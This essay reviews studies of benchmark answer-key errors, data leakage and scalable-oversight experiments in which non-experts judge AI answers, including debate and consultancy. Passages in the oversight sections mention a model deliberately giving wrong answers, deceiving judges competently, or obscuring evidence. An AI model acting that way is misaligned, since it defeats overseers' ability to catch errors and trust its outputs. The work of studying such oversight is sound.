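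Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted website, often that of the National Health Service. Participants read up to two of ten everyday scenarios, chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

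The control group's odds of naming at least one relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the AI users. Fewer than 34.5% of the AI users' answers included one, so given the odds ratio, the control group's rate was no more than about 48%. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a level of care, where overall accuracy was 43.0%, compared with 20% for random guessing.

The models did far better when they were given the full scenarios directly, without participants, naming a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. Even so, each model mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of its conversations or more, so many participants saw a correct suggestion and left it out of their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation,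 of which 34.0% were correct. The participants' final lists were only slightly better, at 38.7%, so participants did little to separate good suggestions from bad ones.

The two trials gave people different tasks, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Zhang's. Zhang's novices could paste a written question into a model, and four in five asked a model directly for the answer at least once. Bean's participants had to decide which symptoms to mention, as a real patient would. They also used models from 2024, which predate the reasoning models Zhang's novices used. The web-only results conflict less, because web users in both trials did much worse than specialists would have.

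Medical questions of this kind suit web users better than graduate science questions do. The descriptions use ordinary, searchable words, official health sites explain the common conditions for a general reader, and many people know the symptoms from experience. The scoring was also lenient, since the first study required only one correct diagnosis out of three and the second only one relevant condition. If 12 minutes of searching adds only four points under these conditions, a novice would probably not gain much more on organic chemistry. Longer searches might still help, since participants in the medical studies spent far less time than Zhang's.

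### Weighing novices against experts

Zhang's web-only scores come from a small and unusual group. Ten people answered the written questions, so one participant with laboratory experience could noticeably affect the result. If there were 60 web-only answers on VCT, two more correct ones would raise the score by more than three percentage points. The comparison between novices with AI and novices with only the web is more reliable, because those with AI did better on seven of the eight task sets.

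Participants also knew which condition they were in, because there is no convincing placebo for an AI model. Someone who expects the web to be useless may give up sooner, particularly on an hourly wage with no bonus, and this would exaggerate the benefit of AI. Secret use of AI by web-only participants would make that benefit look smaller. The researchers logged all use of the models on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere.

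The gaps between experts and novices, 17 points on VCT and 21 points on HPCT, are approximate because the two groups did not answer identical sets of questions. According to the *Beam* report, the HPCT experts answered questions chosen to suit their specialties.

The time limits probably narrowed those gaps, since novices had up to 90 minutes and experts at most 30. Extra time did little for the web-only novices, but experts can understand what they find and might well have improved with another hour. Because the limits were unequal, the trial also does not establish that novices with AI are better than experts. The scores of novices with AI rose on HPCT as they worked, so the longer limit may explain part of their lead on that test. The experts had no AI models, so the trial does not show what trained biologists would have scored with the same help.

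## Wrong answer keys, leaked answers and AI inside search

GPQA's gap of 31 percentage points between experts and non-experts dates from 2023. Non-experts with web search might do better today, because the questions have been public for three years and search engines now put AI-written summaries above their links. The gap may also have been inaccurate from the start, because GPQA scored both groups against an answer key that probably contains mistakes.

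### Faulty questions in GPQA

The best count of unreliable questions in GPQA Diamond comes from *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of flawed solutions for research on oversight. Its expert reviewers disagreed with some of the question writers, and the project marked 7 of the 198 questions, or 3.5%, as unreliable. For several of these, one of GPQA's original checkers had already expressed doubt about the answer. The count is approximate because the new experts could be wrong where they disagreed with a writer, or share the writer's mistake where they agreed.

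A question with an error can still have a usable answer key. The disputed question about Kraus operators also had a wrong coefficient in one of its matrices, but a physicist could tell which option the writer meant.

Diamond should have fewer wrong keys than the full collection. Expert checkers usually disagree with a wrong key, and the filter then removes the question, unless the checkers share the writer's mistake. The rule about non-experts slightly favors keeping wrongly keyed questions, because it counts non-experts who find the true answer to such a question as having failed. If non-experts match correct keys 34% of the time and wrong keys 25% of the time, the rule keeps 73% of the correctly keyed questions and 84% of the wrongly keyed ones.

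Daily News' *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken* gives a much higher figure. This unsigned summary describes an audit of GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MMMU-Pro that found faults in up to 12% of the questions. It also reports that the best models scored about 98% on cleaned versions. The summary does not identify the auditor or the set the 12% applies to, so it is weak evidence about Diamond. A 12% fault rate in Diamond would also be hard to reconcile with current scores, because the best models miss fewer than 5% of its questions and would therefore have to match the key on more than half of the faulty ones.

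### A statistical search for wrong keys

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel looked for wrong answer keys without solving the questions. They collected answers from 114 AI models to almost 21,000 questions in seven benchmarks, including 165 from Diamond, and checked whether stronger models matched each key more often than weaker ones.

Item response theory, which comes from the design of human exams, describes each question with a curve:

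P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here P is the chance that a model gives the keyed answer, θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape, and a sets its steepness. The floor, c, is the chance for a very weak model, and the ceiling, d, is the chance for an arbitrarily strong one. On a sound question with four options, the curve should climb from about 25% to nearly 100%. If the key is wrong, weak models still match it about a quarter of the time by guessing, but strong models find the true answer instead, so the curve falls toward zero as ability increases.

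Land and Bikel fitted the curve to each question twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0. They flagged the 874 questions across the seven benchmarks for which the zero ceiling explained the answers better. They then had GPT-5.4 read the reasoning of models on both sides of each disagreement, and it judged 81% of the flagged questions to be mislabeled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the others. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) used another method to pick out questions for expert review on nine benchmarks, and the reviewers found real problems in up to 84% of them.

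Six of the 165 Diamond questions were flagged. Land and Bikel did not think non-experts could reliably decide whether those answer keys were right, so they recorded every GPQA key as correct and counted the six as false alarms. They explain the flags by saying that strong models had settled on a plausible wrong option. This explanation assumes that the keys are right, and a wrong key would produce the same pattern. They acknowledge that the two cases cannot be distinguished from the models' answers, and they treat flagged questions as a list for review.

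Neither the six flags nor their description as false alarms therefore shows whether Diamond's keys are correct. If 81% of the flagged questions were faulty, as on the other benchmarks, Diamond would have about five faulty questions among the 165, or 3%. That is close to the 3.5% in *FindTheFlaws*, but the 81% comes from very different material, and the two lists may not contain the same questions.

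GPT-5.4 is also likely to favor the answers of other strong models when it acts as the judge. Removing it from the panel of 114 left the ranking of suspicious questions almost unchanged, but the remaining models could still make the same mistakes. Someone trained in the field has to read the questions, because an auditor without that training is in much the same position as GPQA's non-experts.

### What experts found in other question sets

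Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review six sets of physics questions. When the grading software had marked a model's answer wrong, the reviewers decided whether the cause was a benchmark error (a wrong key or a badly posed question), a grader error (a correct answer that the software failed to recognize) or a mistake by the model.

The physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a broad collection of expert-written questions, had 202 questions without images. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed 98 of them on every attempt, with up to five attempts each. Reviewers attributed 86 of these failures to the benchmark, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. In one case, the question's writer did the algebra correctly but made an arithmetic error in the last line, so the answer key gave a negative value for a ratio that cannot be negative.

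Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 faulty questions from this set instead of correcting their keys. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.3% on the original 202 questions and 78.7% on the remaining 116. Those scores correspond to about 96 and 91 correct answers, so the percentage rose because the set became smaller.

On other sets, the reviewers repaired questions and keys where they could, or the improvement came mostly from better grading.

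| Question set | Changes to the questions | Number of questions | GPT-5.6 Sol's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 86 removed | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 29 repaired, 1 removed | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% |
| CritPt | 19 repaired, 2 removed, 14 not reviewed | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% |
| PHYBench | 13 removed | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% |

CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on the theory of solids and liquids, gives the clearest evidence about wrong keys and badly posed questions, because the reviewers checked every question, whether or not the model had failed it, and used the same grader before and after the repairs. On CritPt, the reviewers worked out their own answers to 56 questions and regraded the model's responses. The model scored 82.6% on these questions before anyone changed their wording, so most of the rise came from differences in evaluation.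 On PHYBench, the grader had rejected 40 correct answers, including P/(3√6), which equals the key's (√6/18)P. GPQA avoids this problem because its answers are letters, although software can still misread which letter a model chose.

The figure for Humanity's Last Exam is less reliable. The reviewers looked only at questions GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, so any wrong key that the model matched stayed in the set. Removing failed questions also raises the model's score, even if the reviewers choose them badly. Ansari and colleagues reply that the model had solved many of the removed questions correctly. But the reviewers could see the model's response and an AI-written preliminary review, which may have swayed them. Two reviewers examined 84 of the 98 failures and disagreed on 24, which a third reviewer decided.

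An audit of medical questions in *From Small to Large* (2026) guarded against some of these biases. The auditor reviewed 612 questions, including 60 that all twelve tested models had answered correctly, without seeing the models' answers or which questions they had missed. It answered each question before rating the key. Because the auditor was itself an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, clinicians still need to review the 125 questions it flagged. Removing those questions raised every model's score by two to three points and left their order almost unchanged. Wrong keys may therefore matter little for ranking models, but they matter more when comparing a model's score with a perfect score or a human baseline.

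Humanity's Last Exam has similar problems in chemistry and biology. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse, which builds AI research agents, found that published literature contradicted about 29% of the answers, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis. The exam's developers then checked a subset of health-related questions and found that experts disagreed with 18% of the answers, or 25% under another way of counting. These figures measure slightly different things, since a paper that conflicts with an answer can itself be wrong.

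The exam's review procedure helps explain the errors. According to The Decoder, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. GPQA's checkers had to answer the questions themselves, which exposes wrong keys far more reliably than reading a plausible solution. FutureHouse also blamed the exam's incentives. Developers who look for questions that AI models fail will tend to collect wrong keys, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong.

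FutureHouse responded by releasing a smaller, vetted set of questions. Zhai, Wang and colleagues also checked and revised the exam in *HLE-Verified* (2026). Ansari and colleagues call the resulting rise in model scores substantial.

### How wrong keys change the expert gap

A measured score combines performance on valid questions with accidental matches to wrong keys. If a share e of the keys is wrong, and a group chooses the wrongly keyed option on a share k of those questions, its accuracy on the valid questions is

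(measured score − e × k) / (1 − e)

If 8% of the answer keys in GPQA's full collection are wrong and experts never choose the wrong answers marked as correct, the experts' measured accuracy of 65% corresponds to 0.65 / 0.92, or about 71%, on the questions with correct keys. The non-experts' corrected score depends on how often they choose the wrong answers marked as correct.

| How often non-experts choose the keyed error | Experts, valid questions | Non-experts, valid questions | Gap |
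|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 70.7% | 37.0% | 33.7 points |
| 25% of the time | 70.7% | 34.8% | 35.9 points |
| Always | 70.7% | 28.3% | 42.4 points |

In all three cases, the true gap is larger than the measured 31 points. Non-experts would always choose a wrong answer that the key marks as correct if, for example, it was a popular misconception that the question writer shared.

Wrong answer keys exaggerate the gap only if experts choose the wrong keyed answers more often than non-experts do, by a wide enough margin. If experts always chose them and non-experts chose them a quarter of the time, the experts' score on valid questions would be 62% and the gap about 27 points. Experts could favor these answers when a mistaken belief is common in their field. But if they always agreed with wrong keys, those keys would not have caused the expert disagreements that GPQA reports.

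Up to 26% of the questions in the full collection may be faulty. If 26% were, and if experts never chose the wrong keyed answers while non-experts chose them a quarter of the time, experts would score 88% on the valid questions and non-experts 37%, a gap of about 51 points. Wrong keys are therefore more likely to have narrowed the measured gap than to have created it.

Correcting for unreliable answer keys changes scores on Diamond only slightly. OpenAI's experts scored 69.7%. Even if they matched none of the seven unreliable keys, their score on the other 191 questions would be only 72.3%, so most of their errors must have other causes.

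Wrong answer keys could have a larger effect in the novice trial, which included questions from Humanity's Last Exam. If 29% of the keys were wrong and novices with AI never gave the wrong answers listed in them, their 27.8% score on that set would correspond to 39% on the questions with correct keys. But the trial may not have used the same set of questions that FutureHouse audited.

### Leaked answers

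GPQA's original non-experts answered the questions before they were published, so leaked answers did not raise their 34% accuracy. If someone repeated the test now, participants could find the questions online. Some participants in the novice biology trial found benchmark questions posted in full.

If new non-experts would score 34% without leaks, but find and copy the key for 10% of the questions, their score will rise by 10% of the 66 points they would otherwise have lost, to about 41%. Some people will find a question without its answer, which makes the rise smaller. An experimenter can limit this effect by blocking pages that host the question set, recording searches and excluding any question a participant found. New questions are safer but cost more, since experts have to write and check them.

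AI models can also see the questions during training. *The Metanym Game* (2026), which proposes a test of models that needs no answer key, includes a comparison with GPQA and cannot rule out such exposure. If every model had benefited equally, all the scores would be too high but the differences between them would remain. Part of the apparent progress of newer and larger models would come from memory, however, if they had seen more of the questions.

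Wrong keys can help researchers detect leaks, because a model has little other reason to agree with them consistently. Land and Bikel found that one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the keys flagged as wrong across the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for other reward models. The Skywork model's developers had trained it on 40 million pairs of answers from public preference data, which may have overlapped with the benchmarks, and they may also have tuned it to do well on them. No reward model stood out in this way on the multiple-choice benchmarks, which included Diamond.

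This method would be weaker on Diamond because few of its keys are in doubt. A capable model can also predict a writer's mistake without having seen the key, particularly if the mistake is a typing error or a common misconception. One of GPQA's authors has suggested that, beyond a certain score, models improve on the set mainly by predicting these mistakes better.

### Web access without AI

Chatbots would have been little help to GPQA's non-experts in 2023, but search results today may begin with an answer from a much better model, even if the person didn't choose to use AI. Researchers who want to know what people can find out for themselves therefore have to ban AI and find ways to enforce the ban.

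Zhang's ban on AI covered the summaries in search results as well as chatbots. Bean's control group could search as they would at home, which is closer to ordinary life but makes the comparison less clean, because participants in this "no AI" group could read AI summaries at the top of search pages.

Web access without AI is now an artificial test condition, but it is still useful for measuring how well people can find and understand sources, and so whether they could check a model's answer independently. It does not predict what a rater with an ordinary browser will submit, because the rater may see an AI summary before any of the sources, even if the company has banned chatbots.

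The ban is also hard to follow because a rater who copies from a strong AI model will finish sooner and look far more accurate than one who obeys the rule. Vals AI lists a score of 94.4% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on Diamond, with a response time of about 20 seconds.

Even partial use of AI could hide the gap between non-experts and experts. Suppose search pages give an AI answer to half the questions, 90% of those answers are correct, and a non-expert copies them all while scoring the usual 34% on the rest. The non-expert's total is 62%, almost the same as the GPQA experts' score, without understanding any more science than before. Real users may gain less, because search engines may run weaker or faster models than the top-ranked ones, and participants in Bean's and Zhang's trials often did worse than the models they were using.

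Copying also removes the independence that makes a human label valuable. If the summary comes from a model that makes the same mistakes as the model being trained, the rater will confirm those mistakes.

### Why the questions are still hard for people

The best models have nearly reached the maximum score on Diamond. On Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page, updated on September 1, 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads with 95.45%, or 189 of the 198 questions, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20%. Vals AI has archived the test and no longer runs it on new models. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists a slightly higher score of 96.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A model that answered every question correctly except the seven marked unreliable would score 96.5%, so the remaining differences between the leaders may come more from unreliable answer keys than from the models' knowledge of science.

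Scores also depend on how the test is run. *The Metanym Game* reports only 80.8% on Diamond for Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a run that counted missing answers as wrong. Counting only answers stated explicitly at the end of a response lowered this to 77.3%. But developers do not seem to have exaggerated their results much. Epoch AI compared developers' own scores for models from 2023 to 2025 with its independent runs and found that they mostly matched. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the developer's score was 86.4% and Epoch AI's was 84.8%, a difference well within the uncertainty.

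None of this makes the questions easier for a person working without AI. The best models' scores on Diamond have more than doubled since 2023, but a physicist who never learned organic chemistry still has to understand the same reactions. The novice biology trial supports this, although it used different questions. Participants with only the web did very badly on tests where the AI models of the time could help novices outscore experts.

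The questions could become easier for people working without AI if someone posted a worked solution online or clearly explained a topic that previously appeared only in specialist papers. AI models may speed this up by adding many explanations to the web, some of them wrong. To find out whether the gap has narrowed, researchers would have to test new non-experts with AI switched off and leaked questions excluded. Model scores don't measure this gap, but they do matter for oversight experiments, because judges have few errors to catch when a model is almost always right.

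## Experiments in which non-experts judge an AI's answers

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues ran the first test of the sandwiching proposal. They found that people who talked to an unreliable AI assistant answered hard questions better than either the people or the assistant could alone.

The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter chat model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful. Five people worked on each of two tasks, the MMLU exam questions and the QuALITY reading test with its five-minute limit. In each group, the researchers left out the one person who had outscored the model without its help. Participants answered 100 questions with the model, then a different 100 without the model or web search. They could question the model however they liked and reset it to clear its memory of the conversation.

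| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four participants with the model, answers combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants took notes on what worked. On MMLU, they learned to trust the model's facts and to distrust its long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question and reset the model between questions to see whether it contradicted itself. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and then searched the story for them.

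The experiment was easier than real oversight in one important way, because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could find out which of their methods worked. This seems to have taught them little, as their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. They were also too confident. On the 84 MMLU questions where their combined confidence reached the maximum of 99%, only 81% of the answers were right.

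### Judging the model or deferring to it

Recchia and colleagues obtained the data and analyzed the conversations. On MMLU, people who asked more questions did worse, the opposite of what we would expect if cross-examining the model exposed its mistakes. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. In a second set of data from the same team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

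This pattern fits the strategy described earlier, in which people answer what they know and defer to the model on the rest. But it doesn't prove that people used that strategy or that questioning the model was useless, because they probably talk longer about harder questions, and they would get more of those wrong anyway.

The scores themselves offer another check. Under the know-or-guess assumption, the participants' 57.2% on MMLU means that they knew about 43% of the answers. If they used this strategy, and the model was as accurate on the remaining questions as on the whole set, their score would be

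0.43 + (0.57 × 0.572) ≈ 76%

The actual score was 75.4%. A match this close is partly luck, since each condition had only 100 questions, but it means that the result could have occurred without anyone catching an error in the model's reasoning.

The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, almost five points below the actual score, and Recchia and colleagues found no link there between the length of a conversation and its outcome. Participants in the reading task could check whether the model's quotations appeared in the story. On MMLU, they could rely only on their own knowledge and the model's consistency.

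If deferring explains most of the MMLU result, the benefit will shrink as models improve. People add accuracy this way only when they have knowledge the model lacks, which happens less often with a stronger model.

### A model that is right three times in four

Recchia and colleagues designed their first study so that participants would have little relevant knowledge of their own. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The AI model was OpenAI's GPT-3.5 according to the description of the method, but GPT-4 according to another passage. When asked directly beforehand, the model had answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly. Participants knew that it was usually but not always right, and they could not consult other sources.

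On their own, participants answered 55% of questions correctly, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. After talking to the model for a median of about seven minutes per question, they reached 71%. The model alone scored 75%, a statistically significant difference, so participants would have done better by asking it once and copying its answer.

The non-experts showed some ability to tell good answers from bad ones. On average, the odds they assigned to the model's answer rose by a factor of about 4.5 when it was right, but still rose by a factor of 2.2 when it was wrong.

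Half of the participants first read two short arguments that the model had written, one for each answer. They moved less toward the model's preferred answer than the other participants did, and they were more often right when the model was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the researchers found no significant benefit in their main test. The result for wrong answers is promising because an overseer's job is to catch them, but it needs repeating because it came from an exploratory analysis that the researchers had not committed to in advance.

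In 72 cases, a participant chose the right answer although the model had originally picked the wrong one, but in only 40 of these did the participant draw out contradictions or piece together the answer from several lines of questioning. In another 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation, and the other 12 involved slips, prior knowledge, a forbidden source or no useful information. Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had got wrong, so the 40 who succeeded through questioning were about 21% of the total. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that was consistently wrong or that deceived people competently.

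### When checking beats simple acceptance

Anyone who accepts every answer will be exactly as accurate as the model. A judge who sometimes overrules it can do better or worse, depending on two rates. Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *f* the share of its right answers that the judge wrongly rejects, and *c* the share of its errors that the judge catches. With two options, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one, so the judge's accuracy is

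a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

This is higher than *a* only if

c > f × a / (1 − a)

A model that is right 75% of the time gives three right answers for every wrong one. A judge who wrongly rejects 10% of the right answers must therefore catch more than 30% of the errors to reject more wrong answers than right ones. This threshold rises steeply as the model improves.

| Model's accuracy | Errors to catch if the judge rejects 5% of right answers | Errors to catch if the judge rejects 10% of right answers |
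|---|---|---|
| 75% | 15% | 30% |
| 80% | 20% | 40% |
| 90% | 45% | 90% |
| 95% | 95% | Impossible |

The best models now score about 95% on GPQA Diamond. With a model that accurate, the judge in the last column would have to catch 190% of the errors to do as well as accepting every answer, which is impossible. Even a judge who caught every error would do worse than accepting every answer if they wrongly rejected more than about 5% of the right ones.

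The participants in the first study fell well short of the break-even point. They reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases (37.5%) where the model had been wrong. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they rejected about 18% of the model's right answers, so they would have needed to catch about 54% of its errors to break even.

Questions with more options are even harder for the judge, because a judge who knows that an answer is wrong still may not know which one is right. A judge who rejects a wrong answer to a four-option question and guesses among the other three will be right only a third of the time. If a model is 75% accurate and the judge wrongly rejects 10% of its right answers, the judge would therefore have to catch more than 90% of the model's errors to be more accurate than the model alone.

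Similar results have been found with other tasks and other kinds of AI. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the people were more accurate than the AI and to hurt when they were less accurate.

A judge can be useful for reasons other than average accuracy, though. If a rater accepts every answer, developers learn nothing they couldn't learn by asking the model, so they can't use the ratings to correct it in training. Accepting everything also offers no protection if a model starts giving wrong answers on purpose. A judge who is a few points less accurate than accepting everything on ordinary questions could therefore still be worth employing if an expert reviews the rejected answers. But the judge has to reject a larger share of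 wrong answers than of right ones, and readers can check this only if experiments report the two rates separately.

### Checking an AI's answer on the web

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave participants more time, better pay and web access. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, most of them graduates, to work through 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The questions again covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, but the Lojban questions tested translation instead of grammar. Domain experts helped prepare the questions and verified the answers.

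For each question, participants first set a slider to show how likely they thought each answer was to be correct. They then read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, along with its reasoning, and set the slider again. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using chatbots, and set the slider a third time. Participants received $17.50 per question.

Half of the participants also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to research. One question, for instance, asked for the better of two Lojban translations of an English sentence about crying at a funeral. The translations differed by one word, and the first suggestion on GPT-4's list was to look up both words.

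The guidance did not help, as participants who had it scored 73% and those who did not scored 74%. Among the first 67 people to finish the study, those with guidance scored slightly lower, at 72% compared with 74%. The researchers then offered $15 for each correct answer and changed the instructions, and the disadvantage disappeared among the remaining 39. The guidance may have failed because its advice was poor, since experts thought that only about 40% of GPT-4's suggestions were likely to steer a non-expert in a useful direction. A long list of suggestions may also have distracted people from better ideas of their own.

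Neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by accepting every GPT-4 answer. Scores in the group without guidance had a standard deviation of only four percentage points, or about two questions out of 48. They would probably have varied more if participants had done their own research and reached their own conclusions. The narrow spread is what we would expect if most participants accepted most of GPT-4's answers.

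### Confirmation bias during research

After 20 minutes of research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than they had been just after reading it, including when the answer was wrong. This happened even among those who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to give it too much weight.

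Checking an AI's answer may make people more confident in a wrong conclusion. An answer contains many separate claims, most of which are true even when the conclusion is false. Someone who looks up three of them and confirms all three may feel surer of the conclusion, although the mistake was in a fourth. The first wave's instructions may have encouraged this by telling people who finished early to spend the remaining minutes verifying claims in the AI's answer. The second wave's instructions didn't tell people to do this, but confidence in wrong answers still rose.

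Bias may be only part of the explanation. When GPT-4 chose a wrong answer, the error may have been subtle, and the web may contain more pages that appear to support the answer than pages that refute it. Even an unbiased searcher would then become more confident in it. Researchers could test this by having other people research the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answer. If those people also became more likely to choose the wrong options, the sources would be the cause.

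On average, research moved participants closer to the truth. In the group without guidance, the odds they assigned to the correct answer roughly doubled between reading GPT-4's answer and finishing their research. This is weak evidence that they could tell right answers from wrong ones, because GPT-4 was right three times out of four, and someone who became more confident in it on every question would show the same kind of improvement. Participants moved toward GPT-4's answer less when it was wrong, so they had some ability to spot its errors, but not enough to be more accurate than GPT-4.

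The rater in the chemistry example could spend half an hour checking honestly and still submit the same wrong label, with more confidence and a list of sources.

### Ten people with only the web

Recchia and colleagues also recruited ten people who could use the web but never saw GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, the same as the group with AI guidance. Their lowest score was 50%, and their two highest, 89.6% and 87.5%, were higher than those of all 106 people in the main study.

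Non-experts with a browser scored 73% on these questions, compared with 34% for those in GPQA, and much of the difference comes from the format. These questions had two options, so blind guessing would earn 50%, and the chance-corrected score is (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 46%. GPQA's non-experts had a chance-corrected score of 12%, so they would have scored about 56% on a two-option test.

The questions themselves probably account for most of the remaining 17 points. GPQA's question writers tried to write questions that non-experts would get wrong, whereas Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that participants were unlikely to know and questions that gave the model the accuracy they wanted. They did not remove questions that non-experts could solve with a search. They adapted the law and surgery questions from existing material so that participants could not find them word for word, but participants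 could still look up the underlying rules. Checking a Lojban translation can take as little as looking up one word in a dictionary. Some participants were also not strictly non-experts, since 16 of the 116 people in the whole study reported professional experience or advanced study in medicine and 10 did in law.

Ten people are too few to estimate the average precisely. Their scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 82%. The researchers also had not planned this group in advance, and they recruited it separately instead of assigning people to it at random. These results therefore don't establish that searching alone is as good as searching with an AI's answer.

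Still, the result raises the possibility that GPT-4's answers held the best researchers back. If one person in five could reach 87.5% with only the web, about 21 of the 106 people in the main study should have been able to, and none did. A simple strategy would also have beaten the actual result. If people with the web can find 46% of the answers and know when they have found one, they could research each question first and accept GPT-4's answer only when the search fails. Their score would then be

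0.46 + (0.54 × 0.75) ≈ 87%

The 87% is optimistic, because people are rarely so sure of what they have and haven't found. But it is 13 points above what participants achieved when they saw the AI's answer first. One of Bowman's participants recommended a similar order, asking the model for separate facts before its answer, to avoid "getting primed into believing false answers".

### Lay raters on GPQA Diamond

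In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 420 people online, without requiring any expertise, and gave them questions from nine sets, including 146 from GPQA Diamond. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The researchers hoped that people and the model would make different mistakes, so that a combination of the two could be more accurate than either alone.

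On the 88 Diamond questions held back for the final test, individual raters scored 38.3%, the majority answer of three raters scored 44.3%, and GPT-5-mini scored 68.2%. The individual raters scored higher than the original non-experts could have averaged on Diamond, given how GPQA's filter worked. This fits the expectation that new people would do better than the filtered scores suggested. However, the raters seem to have been free to use AI tools as well, so their score does not cleanly measure accuracy with web search alone.

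Xu and colleagues first tried routing, in which a computer uses the raters' and the model's stated confidence to decide whose answer to take. At best, this raised accuracy on Diamond from 68.2% to 69.3%, a gain of one question. Across all the sets in the comparison, the gain was 0.4 points. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence was little help in identifying these questions.

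The researchers then took the questions on which the model was least confident and showed raters its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. They gained 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly, but only 5.3 points on those it had answered wrongly, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Raters tended to favor the first answer even when the second was right. As in Recchia's studies, assistance mostly helped people agree with the model when it was right.

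Only 12 of these low-confidence questions in the final test came from Diamond, too few to support a conclusion about graduate science. On these, raters' individual accuracy was 36.1% without help and 44.4% with the two suggestions. It fell to 16.7% when the model instead split each question into smaller ones and passed the hardest parts to people. Splitting up a science question may not help someone who can't answer the parts, but with so few questions the drop could have many causes.

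*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an earlier project, had more success with an easier task. Participants rated the factual accuracy of single AI-written sentences, some with help from an AI-written fact-check and a warning that it could mislead. Xu and colleagues give the project's headline scores as 80.6% for people alone, 87.7% for the AI and 89.3% for a combination. People alone scored much closer to the AI than they did on Diamond, so they had more to contribute.

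### Debates in front of human judges

A judge who sees only one side's argument may never learn what is wrong with it. Debate is meant to solve this by giving a second model a reason to point out the first model's errors. In the two best-known tests with human judges, Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) used questions about a text that the debaters could read and the judges could not. The judges therefore lacked information from the text but not background knowledge.

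Both teams compared debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for an answer assigned by the experimenters, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask questions. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which summarizes these experiments, judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate. Many of the human judges' errors in Michael's consultancies occurred because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Recchia and colleagues report that in Khan's experiments, stronger consultants made judges less accurate because judges agreed with them more often. But in earlier experiments, short debates about QuALITY stories did not improve judges' accuracy, even though the stories were hidden from them.

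Researchers disagree about what the successes imply for expert questions. Kenton and colleagues point out that hiding a text from a judge is an artificial limit. They also found that, with AI models as judges and no hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

Recchia and colleagues object to the comparison with consultancy. A consultant who is wrong half the time is easy to beat, since a judge who always agrees will score only 50%. In real use, people would ask a model for the answer it considers best, which is called open consultancy, and a good model would usually be right. Writing in 2025, they knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model, and none did in either of their own studies.

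Carro and colleagues, who used no hidden text, provide the most direct evidence on judges who lack knowledge. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, with three turns each of at most 100 words. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while in consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The gain from debate is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic, which should put starting accuracy near 50%. The consultancy group did start near 50%, so the debate group's 41.3% may have been partly bad luck, and some of its improvement may have been regression to the mean. The percentages are also consistent with only 92 judges, in which case 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing.

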